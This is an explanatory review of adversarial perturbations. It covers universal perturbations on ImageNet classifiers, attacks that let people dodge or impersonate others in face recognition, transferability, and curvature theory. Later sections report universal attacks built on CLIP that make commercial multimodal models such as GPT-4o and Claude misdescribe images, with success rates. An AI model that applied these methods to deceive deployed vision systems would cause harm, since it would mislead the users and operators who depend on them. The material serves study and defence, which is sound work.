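# Adversarial attacks that carry over to other images: universal perturbations, person-specific masks and manifold-based attacks

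## Adversarial perturbations, face recognition and what it means for an attack to generalise

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while a person still sees the same thing. In computer vision the input is an image, and the alteration, or perturbation, is usually a faint pattern of changes to the pixel values. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For every image they tried, they found a barely visible perturbation that caused an error. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network classifying about half of them correctly, while computed perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that strength reduced its accuracy to zero.

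Attackers usually compute such a pattern for one image at a time. Whether it also works on other images, including other photographs of the same person, depends a good deal on how they computed it.

### Computing a perturbation for one image

Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

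maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16, often written as 16/255, allows each value to move by at most 16 steps up or down. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) stayed at or below 16 in most of their experiments because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Small changes can also be defined in ways other than a limit on each pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the same maximisation over an arbitrary set of allowed perturbations. This wider form also covers attacks that alter a facial expression, where many pixels change a lot but the face still looks natural.

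The early methods for solving this problem are now history, though most later attacks build on them. Szegedy and colleagues had posed it the other way round, looking for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, and needed a slow numerical optimiser. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

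x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and the method moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Kurakin and colleagues instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Projected gradient descent, the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is nearly the same procedure but starts from a random point within the budget.

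Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, then a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. The largest change within the budget ε comes from δ = ε · sign(w). With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, this changes the score by εmn. The total can be large even though each pixel contributes very little, because an image has many pixels and their contributions all have the same sign.

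That solution does not depend on the image x, so for a linear model the best perturbation is the same for every image of a class. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten 3s and 7s. Adding one fixed pattern to the digits of one class and subtracting it from those of the other raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though the pattern could change each pixel by as much as a quarter of the pixel range. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so the best pattern for one image is generally not the best for another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single pattern can still fool a deep network on most images.

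### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and surrogate models

All of these methods use the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. An attack with full access to the model's architecture and parameters is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. The attacker then usually computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and submits it to the target model.

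In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent only 800 queries to each of two commercial classification services, hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a simple surrogate for each service on its answers. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial inputs computed on its surrogate, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

Attacks transfer far less reliably between large image classifiers. In a benchmark of 1,000 images, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on one network, ResNet-50, with a budget of 16, and tested them on others. The iterated gradient method caused errors on 99.6% of the images on ResNet-50 itself, but on only 17.7% on Inception-v3, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.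 The cruder one-step method reached only 49.2% on ResNet-50 but did better on the other two, with 32.8% and 11.9%. It seems that the more closely an attack fits one model, the less well it may transfer to others, although the better recent methods in the same benchmark do well both on the original model and on others. An attack can overfit in this way to an image as well as to a model.

### How face recognition works, and how attacks on it count as successes

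A face recognition system has to deal with people who were not in its training data, so it compares photographs instead of picking from a fixed list of labels as an ordinary classifier does. As Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, the system finds and aligns the face in a photograph, and a neural network turns it into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The system then compares two embeddings, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person.

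The probe is the photograph to be identified, and the gallery is the set of stored photographs. Verification compares a probe with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a whole gallery for the best match. In both cases the operator chooses the threshold, and loosening it to reject the right person less often also means accepting more strangers.

An attacker may want to dodge, which means not being recognised as oneself, or to impersonate, which means being recognised as a particular other person. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging obfuscation. It need not be malicious, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) mentions people who want to escape excessive surveillance. Impersonation is generally harder because the altered face's embedding has to be close to one particular embedding, while a dodging face's embedding only has to be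 far enough from its owner's. The perturbation budgets in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) are consistent with this, at 8 for dodging and 16 for impersonation on the same kind of face pairs.

The objective also changes because there is no label to get wrong. A dodging attack maximises the distance between the embedding of the altered photograph and the embedding of a reference photograph of the same person. An impersonation attack minimises the distance to the embedding of a reference photograph of the target. In both cases, the attacker must choose one or more reference photographs to compute the attack against.

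Three success rates recur in the experiments. For ordinary classifiers, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. An image that the model already misclassified still counts if its predicted label changes. In face recognition, the attack success rate is the share of impersonation attempts that the system accepts, though Wang and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of adversarial examples that a classifier gets wrong. For dodging, the protection success rate is the share of probes that the system fails to identify.

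The two face measures are hard to interpret without the test conditions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Point-wise Attack Is Not Enough*, set the threshold at a false accept rate of 0.01, meaning that about one in a hundred pairs of different people would pass as the same person. A stricter threshold would lower every attack success rate they report. Some unaltered photographs also pass. With Mobileface, one of their face recognition models, and one set of photographs, the rate was 8.43% before any attack, so only the increase above that rate should be attributed to the attack.

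### Four senses of generalising

When a paper claims that an attack generalises, what has changed between computing the attack and testing it? There are at least four possibilities.

An attack can generalise to new images, meaning that the same perturbation still works when the attacker adds it to them. A universal perturbation has to work on images of every kind, while a person-specific mask, a fixed pattern for all photographs of one person, has to work only on that person's pictures. Generalising to a new model is different. Papernot and colleagues define transferability by counting the inputs x for which a second model changes its answer between x and x + δₓ. The subscript means that each perturbation stays with the image it was computed for, and only the model changes. The fooling rate of a universal perturbation instead uses a single δ, without a subscript, for all x.

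An attack can also generalise across photographs of the target, so that the same adversarial image works when it is compared with a different photograph. This question hardly arises for an ordinary classifier, which has no reference photographs, but it is central to face recognition, where the attacker seldom knows which photograph of the target the system has stored. Li and colleagues found that impersonation attacks computed against one photograph of a target did worse against other photographs of the same person. They attributed this to overfitting to incidental features of the one photograph, such as expression or make-up.

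Suppose that a system holds two reference photographs of one person, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and that two faces match when the cosine of their embeddings is at least 0.4. Real embeddings have many more dimensions. All the vectors here have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. The person alters a new photograph to avoid matching the first reference, and its embedding is then (0.28, 0.96). Its cosine with the first reference is 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the two do not match. Its cosine with the second is 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.80, well above the threshold, so the system still recognises the person.

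This attack succeeded against the only reference used to compute it. A probe at (0.28, −0.96) would have scored the same 0.28 against (1, 0) and −0.35 against (0.8, 0.6), escaping both. An objective that contains only one reference gives the two probes the same value, so which one the attacker finds is a matter of luck. Impersonation can fail in the same way. A stranger whose altered face lands at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 against (1, 0), which is enough to pass as this person, but exactly 0 against (0.8, 0.6). If the system accepts a match with any stored photograph, a larger gallery makes dodging harder, because the attacker has to escape every picture, and impersonation easier, because matching one is enough.

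An attack transfers across models when it succeeds on a model that was not used to compute it. Wang and colleagues' benchmark is about this kind of transfer, which does not show whether the perturbation would work on other images. An adversarial example could cause errors on every classifier even if its perturbation had no effect when added to another photograph.

Finally, attacks differ in how well they survive physical conditions such as printing, lighting, distance and the camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and counted how many the model then classified correctly. With a budget of 16 and randomly chosen images, this process undid 12.5% of the one-step attacks and 40.4% of the iterated ones. They suspected that the iterated method depends on finer adjustments between pixels, which a camera easily destroys. The later *Imperceptible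 Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that, with budgets up to 16, printing destroyed both kinds of perturbation unless the attack had taken the printing into account. That test used only six images and a different printer and camera, so the safest reading is that survival varies a lot with the equipment.

Papers often call all of this "transferability". *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses the word both for moving a perturbation to a different image and for moving it to a different model. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that their examples "transferred" to the combination of camera and classifier. Kilany and Mahfouz use the term only for transfer to new models, which Szegedy and colleagues had called "cross model generalization". Li and colleagues use "generalization" mostly for new photographs of the target. Some authors separate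 these senses. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, distinguish cross-model, cross-image and cross-environment generalisation, though their scheme does not cover a change of reference photograph.

The loose wording can hide a real disagreement. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) state in *X-Transfer Attacks* that perturbations computed for a single sample cannot achieve "cross-data" transferability, because they are tailored to that sample. The object detection survey lists that kind of transfer as something to measure. "Cannot" is probably too strong, since a pattern computed for one image may work on another by chance or because the two images are alike, but it is fair to expect that it often will not. In *OPOM*, a study of masks that protect people from face recognition, Zhong and Deng (2022) measure transfer to new images and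 transfer to new models separately. They test "individual universality" with the same model and new images, and "model transferability" with the same images and new models. If a test changes both at once and the attack fails, the result does not show which change was responsible.

### The data manifold and latent space

A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers. Almost every choice of those numbers gives meaningless static, and only a tiny fraction could plausibly be photographs of a face. Turning the head a little, moving the lamp or raising the corners of the mouth changes one plausible face into another, and every picture along the way is a plausible face too. There are far fewer such directions of change than there are pixels. The data manifold is this low-dimensional set of plausible images, which can be pictured as a thin curved sheet in a very large room.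 A perturbation that adjusts each pixel separately will usually lead off the sheet, to an image that looks like a face with a trace of static. An attack that stays on the sheet produces an on-manifold adversarial example, which is itself a plausible image of its true class.

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of real faces, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, which turns a short vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers, into an image. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. Every latent vector gives a point on the approximate manifold, just as every pair of latitude and longitude gives a point on the Earth's surface. A small move in latent space typically turns one plausible face into a slightly different one. An attacker can therefore search over latent vectors instead of pixels, computing the gradient of the loss through the generator. This restricts the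 search to images the generator can produce, which may leave out some real faces and include some images that don't look real.

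## One perturbation for most images: the ImageNet experiment of 2017

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard presented *Universal adversarial perturbations* at a computer vision conference in 2017. They computed universal perturbations for six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how often each one changed a classifier's label for photographs that were not used to compute the perturbation.

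### Building the perturbation from many images

Let k(x) be the label that the network gives to image x. The team wanted a single perturbation δ, within a budget ε, such that k(x + δ) differs from k(x) for at least a chosen share of images. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. Add the current δ to the image x. If the label already differs from k(x), move on to the next image.
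2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra push Δ that changes the label, so that k(x + δ + Δ) ≠ k(x).
3. Replace δ with δ + Δ.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not. When the budget limits each pixel value, this means clipping every value of δ to between −ε and ε. When it limits the overall length of δ, it means shrinking the whole vector.

After each pass through the images, the algorithm counts how many of them fool the network when δ is added, and it stops once the share is high enough. It usually needs several passes because a push that helps with one image, or the projection in step 4, can undo the effect on an earlier image. Step 2 can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so the team used DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the edge of the class as flat and steps towards it. The procedure relies on the network's predictions and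 doesn't use the correct labels.

The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation that fits the budget, not the shortest one, and many fit. The team produced five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, by shuffling the training images. The perturbations looked alike, but any two were at least 84 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular.

### Fooling rates on new images and new networks

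The team used two alternative limits on the size of the perturbation. One allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10. The other capped the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) at 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for the average image. For each network, they computed the perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 validation images.

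With the budget of 10 per pixel value, the perturbation for VGG-F changed the labels of 93.7% of the validation images. The rate was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks, and lowest for VGG-19, at 77.8%. The rates for these three networks were almost the same on the training images, at 93.8%, 85.4% and 77.8%. Across all six networks and both budgets, the training and validation rates differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations, which were learned from 10,000 images, hardly overfitted.

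A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for the one computed from 10,000. Those 500 images could cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so the perturbation must have worked on many images from classes absent from that set.

The team also tried each perturbation on the other five networks. The table gives the fooling rates, in percent, on the validation images with a budget of 10.

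| Computed on | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5 | 78.9 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| VGG-19 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| CaffeNet | 48.0 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 47.4 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

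The diagonal entries test each perturbation on new images but with the network it was computed for, and the other entries change the network as well. New images alone barely lower the fooling rate, so nearly all of the drop away from the diagonal comes from the change of network. Perturbations transfer best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer is also asymmetric. The VGG-16 perturbation fools ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, while the ResNet-152 perturbation fools VGG-16 on only 47.0%.

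### Single-image perturbations at the same strength

The team tested whether the algorithm needed many images, or whether any perturbation of the same size, including one computed for a single photograph, would have worked as well. They scaled several kinds of perturbation to the same length and added each to the validation images given to CaffeNet. At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on about 85% of the images, and a random vector fooled it on only 10%.

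Perturbations computed for one randomly picked image, using either DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method, fell between these two. The team also tried the sum of the single-image perturbations for all the training images, and the average ImageNet image. Each of these fooled less than half of the validation images.

This comparison directly measures how poorly a single-image perturbation works on other images, under conditions that favored it. The shortest perturbation that fools an image can't be longer than a universal perturbation that fools the same image. The team therefore had to lengthen the DeepFool perturbation to match the universal one, often far beyond what its own image required, and it still did much worse. The comparison used only one randomly picked image, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with the starting image.

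The sum includes a contribution from every training image, as the universal perturbation may, but it probably performs poorly because each contribution is computed independently of the others. The algorithm for the universal perturbation computes each contribution with the earlier ones already applied, and adds nothing for an image that δ already fools.

### Why images can share a perturbation

The decision boundary is the surface in pixel space where the network's predicted label changes. The shortest perturbation that fools the network on an image points along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r, and let n be the normal, scaled to length 1. A perturbation δ then fools the network on that image if n · δ ≥ r, meaning that δ has a component of at least r in the direction of n.

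If two images both lie at distance r from their boundaries and the normals to those boundaries are at right angles, the shortest perturbation for the first image has length r and points along its normal. That perturbation brings the second image no closer to its boundary, even when stretched. A perturbation that fools both must move r along each normal, so by Pythagoras its length is at least r√2. For N images whose normals are all at right angles, the shortest shared perturbation has length r√N. With 10,000 such images, that is 100 times the length needed for one.

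If the two normals are 60 degrees apart, the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier on both images points halfway between the normals, 30 degrees from each, and its length is only r / cos 30° = 1.155r. The first image's own perturbation reaches r · cos 60° = 0.5r towards the second boundary, so the attacker must stretch it to 2r to fool the classifier on both. The 2017 algorithm first moves r along the first normal, then adds the missing 0.5r along the second. The resulting perturbation has length 1.32r, between the other two.

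A short universal perturbation can therefore exist only if the normals of the real boundaries are related. To test this, the team computed the shortest perturbation for each validation image on CaffeNet, scaled them to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly its columns are concentrated along a series of perpendicular directions, from the most important to the least. If all the normals were parallel, only one singular value would differ from zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those for random directions, which means that a subspace with relatively few dimensions contains most of the normals.

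The team then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of images, against 10% for a random vector from the whole pixel space, so the shared subspace also matters for new images. The algorithm's perturbation reached 85%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* attributes the gap to the algorithm picking a particular direction within the subspace instead of a random one.

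### The theory of flat and curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this picture in two theorems. Both assume for simplicity that every image is the same distance from its boundary, and they use that distance as the unit of length.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, and that an m-dimensional subspace contains at least a fraction 1 − c of the length of almost every normal. There is then a single vector δ, with

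‖δ‖ ≤ √(e·m) / (q(1 − c)), where e ≈ 2.718,

that changes the label of all but a share q of the images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. To prove this, the team drew δ at random from the subspace and showed that such a vector works, on average, for at least a share 1 − q of the images. At least one vector must then do as well as the average.

The attacker needs to be able to add or subtract the perturbation because images on opposite sides of a flat boundary must move in opposite directions to cross it. In a two-class linear model, such as the one Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used for handwritten 3s and 7s, a perturbation that moves one class across the boundary moves the other further away.

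The bound depends mainly on m, the number of shared dimensions. A random vector from the whole pixel space has to be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary to cross it, where d is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. If the normals lie in a subspace of only 100 dimensions, the factor is √100 = 10. The theorem's guarantee is looser, allowing δ to be up to 82 times as long as the distance to the boundary when m = 100, c = 0 and q = 0.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that m typically exceeds the number of classes for deep networks, which makes the bound larger still. They concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully explain why such small universal perturbations work.

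The second theorem drops the assumption about normals and relies on curvature instead. For example, an image inside a disk of radius 5, at a distance of 1 from the edge, can leave the disk by moving 1 straight towards the nearest part of the edge. It can also leave by moving 3 sideways, since the centre is 4 away and 3² + 4² = 5². If the edge were a straight line, no sideways move would cross it. A boundary that bends around the image like this is positively curved. In the disk, a sideways move works equally well to the left and to the right, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between adding and subtracting the perturbation.

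Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed an m-dimensional subspace in which most directions have this property for almost every image. More exactly, take the plane through an image that contains its normal and a random direction from the subspace. With probability at least 1 − b, the boundary in that plane has a curvature of at least κ. The theorem also requires a quadratic surface to describe the edge of the class well enough out to the full length of δ. Under these conditions there is a single vector δ, with

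‖δ‖ ≤ √(2 ln(2/q) / m) / κ + 1/√κ,

that fools the network on at least a share 1 − q − b of the images. For m = 100, q = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, this comes to 5.3 times the distance to the boundary, much shorter than the 82 of the flat model. The normals may point anywhere, as long as the images share directions in which their boundaries curve.

The evidence that real networks satisfy these conditions is good but partial. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network trained on the ten classes of tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature of the boundary around 100 training images and selected the most curved directions. The boundary was also positively curved in these directions, on average, around 1,000 validation images, as long as the subspace the directions spanned was small enough.

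They then drew random vectors from the subspace, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of the validation images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to do about as well. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network clearly less often, which supports the view that curvature matters more.

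The theorem's condition is stronger than average curvature at the boundary, because it has to hold in most of the individual planes and some distance away from the boundary. For CaffeNet, the ImageNet network, the evidence consists of pictures of cross-sections. In these, the boundary is nearly flat in random directions but curves strongly in the direction of the universal perturbation, although the algorithm is not designed to find curved directions. LeNet and another small network also share some of their curved directions, which may be why universal perturbations transfer across models.

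### Retraining against known perturbations

The 2017 team tried to make VGG-F resistant to universal perturbations by retraining it. They computed ten perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more rounds. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure once raised the rate to 80.0%, and further repetitions never brought it below 76.2%.

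Under the curvature theory, this may be because the subspace contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, so a network that has learned to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that the ten perturbations also stay fixed while the network changes, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the attack keeps adapting. Later defences update the perturbation along with the network. An early version took about 20 times as much computation as normal training, and a successor called universal adversarial training removed most of the extra computation by updating both at once.

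### Universal attacks built on CLIP

The 2017 algorithm handles one image at a time and converges slowly. Newer methods treat the perturbation like the weights of a network and improve it with gradients from batches of images. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one of these methods has a fooling rate of 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152, compared with 78.3% and 84.0% in 2017. Some methods need no ImageNet photographs. One that uses artificial jigsaw patterns reaches 89.5% on VGG-16 and 65.4% on ResNet-152, which fits an account of universal perturbations as features in their own right.

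The attacker in these tests can still inspect the target model. Recent work removes that condition by using CLIP, a publicly available model whose image and text encoders are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many systems that answer questions about images use a CLIP encoder to process them, which makes CLIP a natural surrogate for the target model.

The X-Transfer attack of Huang and colleagues looks for one perturbation, with a budget of 12, that moves every image's vector as far as possible from its original position. It draws on a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders but uses only a few at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. The team tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool. Averaged over eight sets of images, it destroyed 48.4% of their accuracy when the attack used a single surrogate encoder, 69.2% with a pool of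 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64. The best earlier universal attack reached 51.6%. Changing the images used to compute the perturbation made little difference, so the gain came mainly from the variety of encoders.

The same perturbation also worked on models that describe images in words, though its effect varied more. On one set of photographs, it reduced the caption score by 64.1% for BLIP2 but only 29.6% for LLaVA.

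A harder task is to make a model classify every image as one chosen thing. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduce UnivIntruder, which does this using a single CLIP model and the name of the target class, such as "hen". The method takes the difference between CLIP's vectors for an image with and without the perturbation. It then adjusts the perturbation to align this difference with the direction from the text vector for the image's true class to the one for "hen". Taking the difference removes much of what is specific to the image, such as a blue tint, because it is present in both vectors. During optimisation, the method also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales, flips and partly covers the perturbed images.

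Xu and colleagues computed the perturbation on photographs from classes outside the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, then tested it on standard ImageNet classifiers. On average, the classifiers labeled 69.7% of the altered images as hens. The perturbation budget was 32, more than three times that of the 2017 experiment. Removing the random transformations lowered the rate more than removing any other component did, to between 0.4% and 11.5% depending on the type of network.

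Xu and colleagues also submitted 100 altered images to commercial services, with a perturbation budget of 16. They report success rates of 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o, including answers that mentioned both the real object and a hen. The rates for answers that named only the hen were 52%, 34% and 16%, respectively. In 24% of cases, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture, which they counted as detection.

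Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent comparison between the images used to compute an attack and new ones, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. The goal was to make a commercial model describe any photograph as if it were a chosen target image. For each of 100 targets, they used 20 photographs to compute the attack and 30 others to test it, with a budget of 16. An attempt counted as successful if the model's captions for the altered photograph and the target were similar enough.

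FOA-Attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, succeeded on GPT-4o in 93.0% of cases when each perturbation was applied to the photograph it was computed for. When Lu and colleagues applied the perturbations to new photographs, the rate dropped to 3.3%. Their own universal attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases on the photographs it was computed from and 61.7% on new ones. It averages over several crops of the target image at each step, gives more weight to the parts of a photograph that can be made to resemble the target, and starts from a perturbation already trained on many other targets. A universal attack without these additions dropped from 66.7% on the original photographs to 38.0% on new ones.

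They also varied the number of photographs used to compute the attack:

| Photographs used | Success on those photographs | Success on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

An attack computed from two photographs can rely on details that only those two have. Using 20 forces it to find something that works on all of them, which lowers its success rate somewhat on the originals but raises it a lot on new photographs. The success rate on new photographs was still rising at 20, so using more would probably have raised it further.

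Success also depends heavily on the target model and on how researchers define success. On Claude, the attack by Lu and colleagues worked on only 15.9% of new photographs, but FOA-Attack reached only 18.0% even on its own photographs. When Lu and colleagues retested UnivIntruder on GPT-4o, it worked on 17.9% of new photographs, far below the 54% that Xu and colleagues had reported. These two figures don't contradict each other, because one test used arbitrary images as targets and the other used a class name, and the tests defined success differently. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and these rates may not hold for them.

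Researchers have also developed universal attacks for models that take several images at once. *LAMP* (2026) reports success rates of 72.6% for captioning and 73.4% for question answering in tests with one such model, Mantis-CLIP, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for X-Transfer.

Universal perturbations cannot exploit every weakness of a model, however. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks on the signals meant to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It measures their effect on the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Perturbations computed separately for each image lowered this probability by 0.41 to 0.71 for one of the signals. A universal perturbation did no better than random noise of the same strength, and the two differed by at most 0.024 across all six combinations of model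 and data.

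## What a reusable perturbation contains: the feature experiments

A universal perturbation and one computed for a single photograph can be equally faint, and both can change a network's answer. But the network responds to them very differently when it receives each one without a photograph. This difference led to a second explanation of universal perturbations, based on the pattern itself instead of the decision boundaries around the images.

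### Correlating the network's scores

Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives every class a score, called a logit, so an ImageNet network produces 1,000 logits for each input. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) treated all 1,000 as one vector, whereas earlier analyses had mostly looked at the highest logit. They recorded this vector for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured how closely the third vector resembled each of the others.

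They used the Pearson correlation coefficient, which for two lists of scores X and Y is

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y),

the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. It is 1 if the scores in one list rise in exact proportion to those in the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Suppose a network with four classes gives an image the scores (9, 1, 1, 1), a perturbation (1, 0, 0, 7) and their sum (3, 2, 1, 6). The scores for the sum have a correlation of 0 with the image's scores and 0.96 with the perturbation's, so the perturbation dominates.

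To check the measure, the team took 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs, added each pair together and ran the sums through VGG-19. The network gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of their two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph had the higher correlation. For the other 555, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) gives the values for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, on VGG-19:

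| Added to the photograph | Correlation with the photograph alone | Correlation with the added pattern alone | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Universal perturbation, no chosen target | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
| Image-specific perturbation, no chosen target | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
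| Image-specific perturbation, target "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion |

With the untargeted image-specific perturbation, the network responds almost as it does to the lorikeet alone, but the scores change just enough to put another parrot first, and this result is unrelated to the perturbation's own scores. With the targeted universal perturbation, the photograph's scores have almost no bearing on the result. The team concluded that universal perturbations contain features, meaning patterns the network responds to in their own right, and that images behave like noise to them. An image-specific perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its image, which would explain why it is of little use on other images.

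The results were similar for a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet, but three photographs are a small sample. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) later used 100 images and examined every layer of VGG-19. In the later layers, the response to an image with a universal perturbation had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the response to the perturbation alone. For image-specific perturbations, this similarity stayed near 0 in all layers. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) reports that an untargeted universal perturbation increasingly dominates the network's response as its fooling rate rises during optimisation.

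Correlation ignores the size of the scores, so it misses part of the perturbation's effect. For the lorikeet photograph alone, the network's highest score is above 20. With the untargeted universal perturbation added, the highest score is about 5, and "Yorkshire terrier" gets a probability of only 6%. The perturbation must therefore suppress the network's response to the bird as well as adding a response of its own.

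Some photographs keep their label when a perturbation is added. A picture of a pineapple did so with the "sea lion" perturbation, and the scores for the combined image had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the photograph and 0.28 with those for the perturbation. The pineapple picture also dominated a photograph of a jeep when the two were combined. The 2021 experiments suggest that fine detail is the reason. In a universal attack on VGG-19 with the target "red panda", the success rate was around 40% for the most resistant classes, which have fine repeating textures such as a peacock's feathers, and 100% for the least resistant, such as plain white washbasins.

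Zhang and colleagues also combined the coarse shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People mostly see the first photograph in these hybrids. In one version of the test, VGG-19 chose the label of the photograph that supplied the fine detail 20.4% of the time, and the label of the one that supplied the coarse shapes only 0.5% of the time. Universal perturbations consist mainly of fine detail, so they can influence the network's prediction more than a photograph that looks much stronger to a person.

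### Targeted perturbations from unrelated images

If images are only background noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should be able to compute one without the network's training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three other datasets: COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes. Their algorithm adds the current perturbation to 32 images at a time and adjusts it to raise the target class's score until that score exceeds all others by a set margin. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 10.

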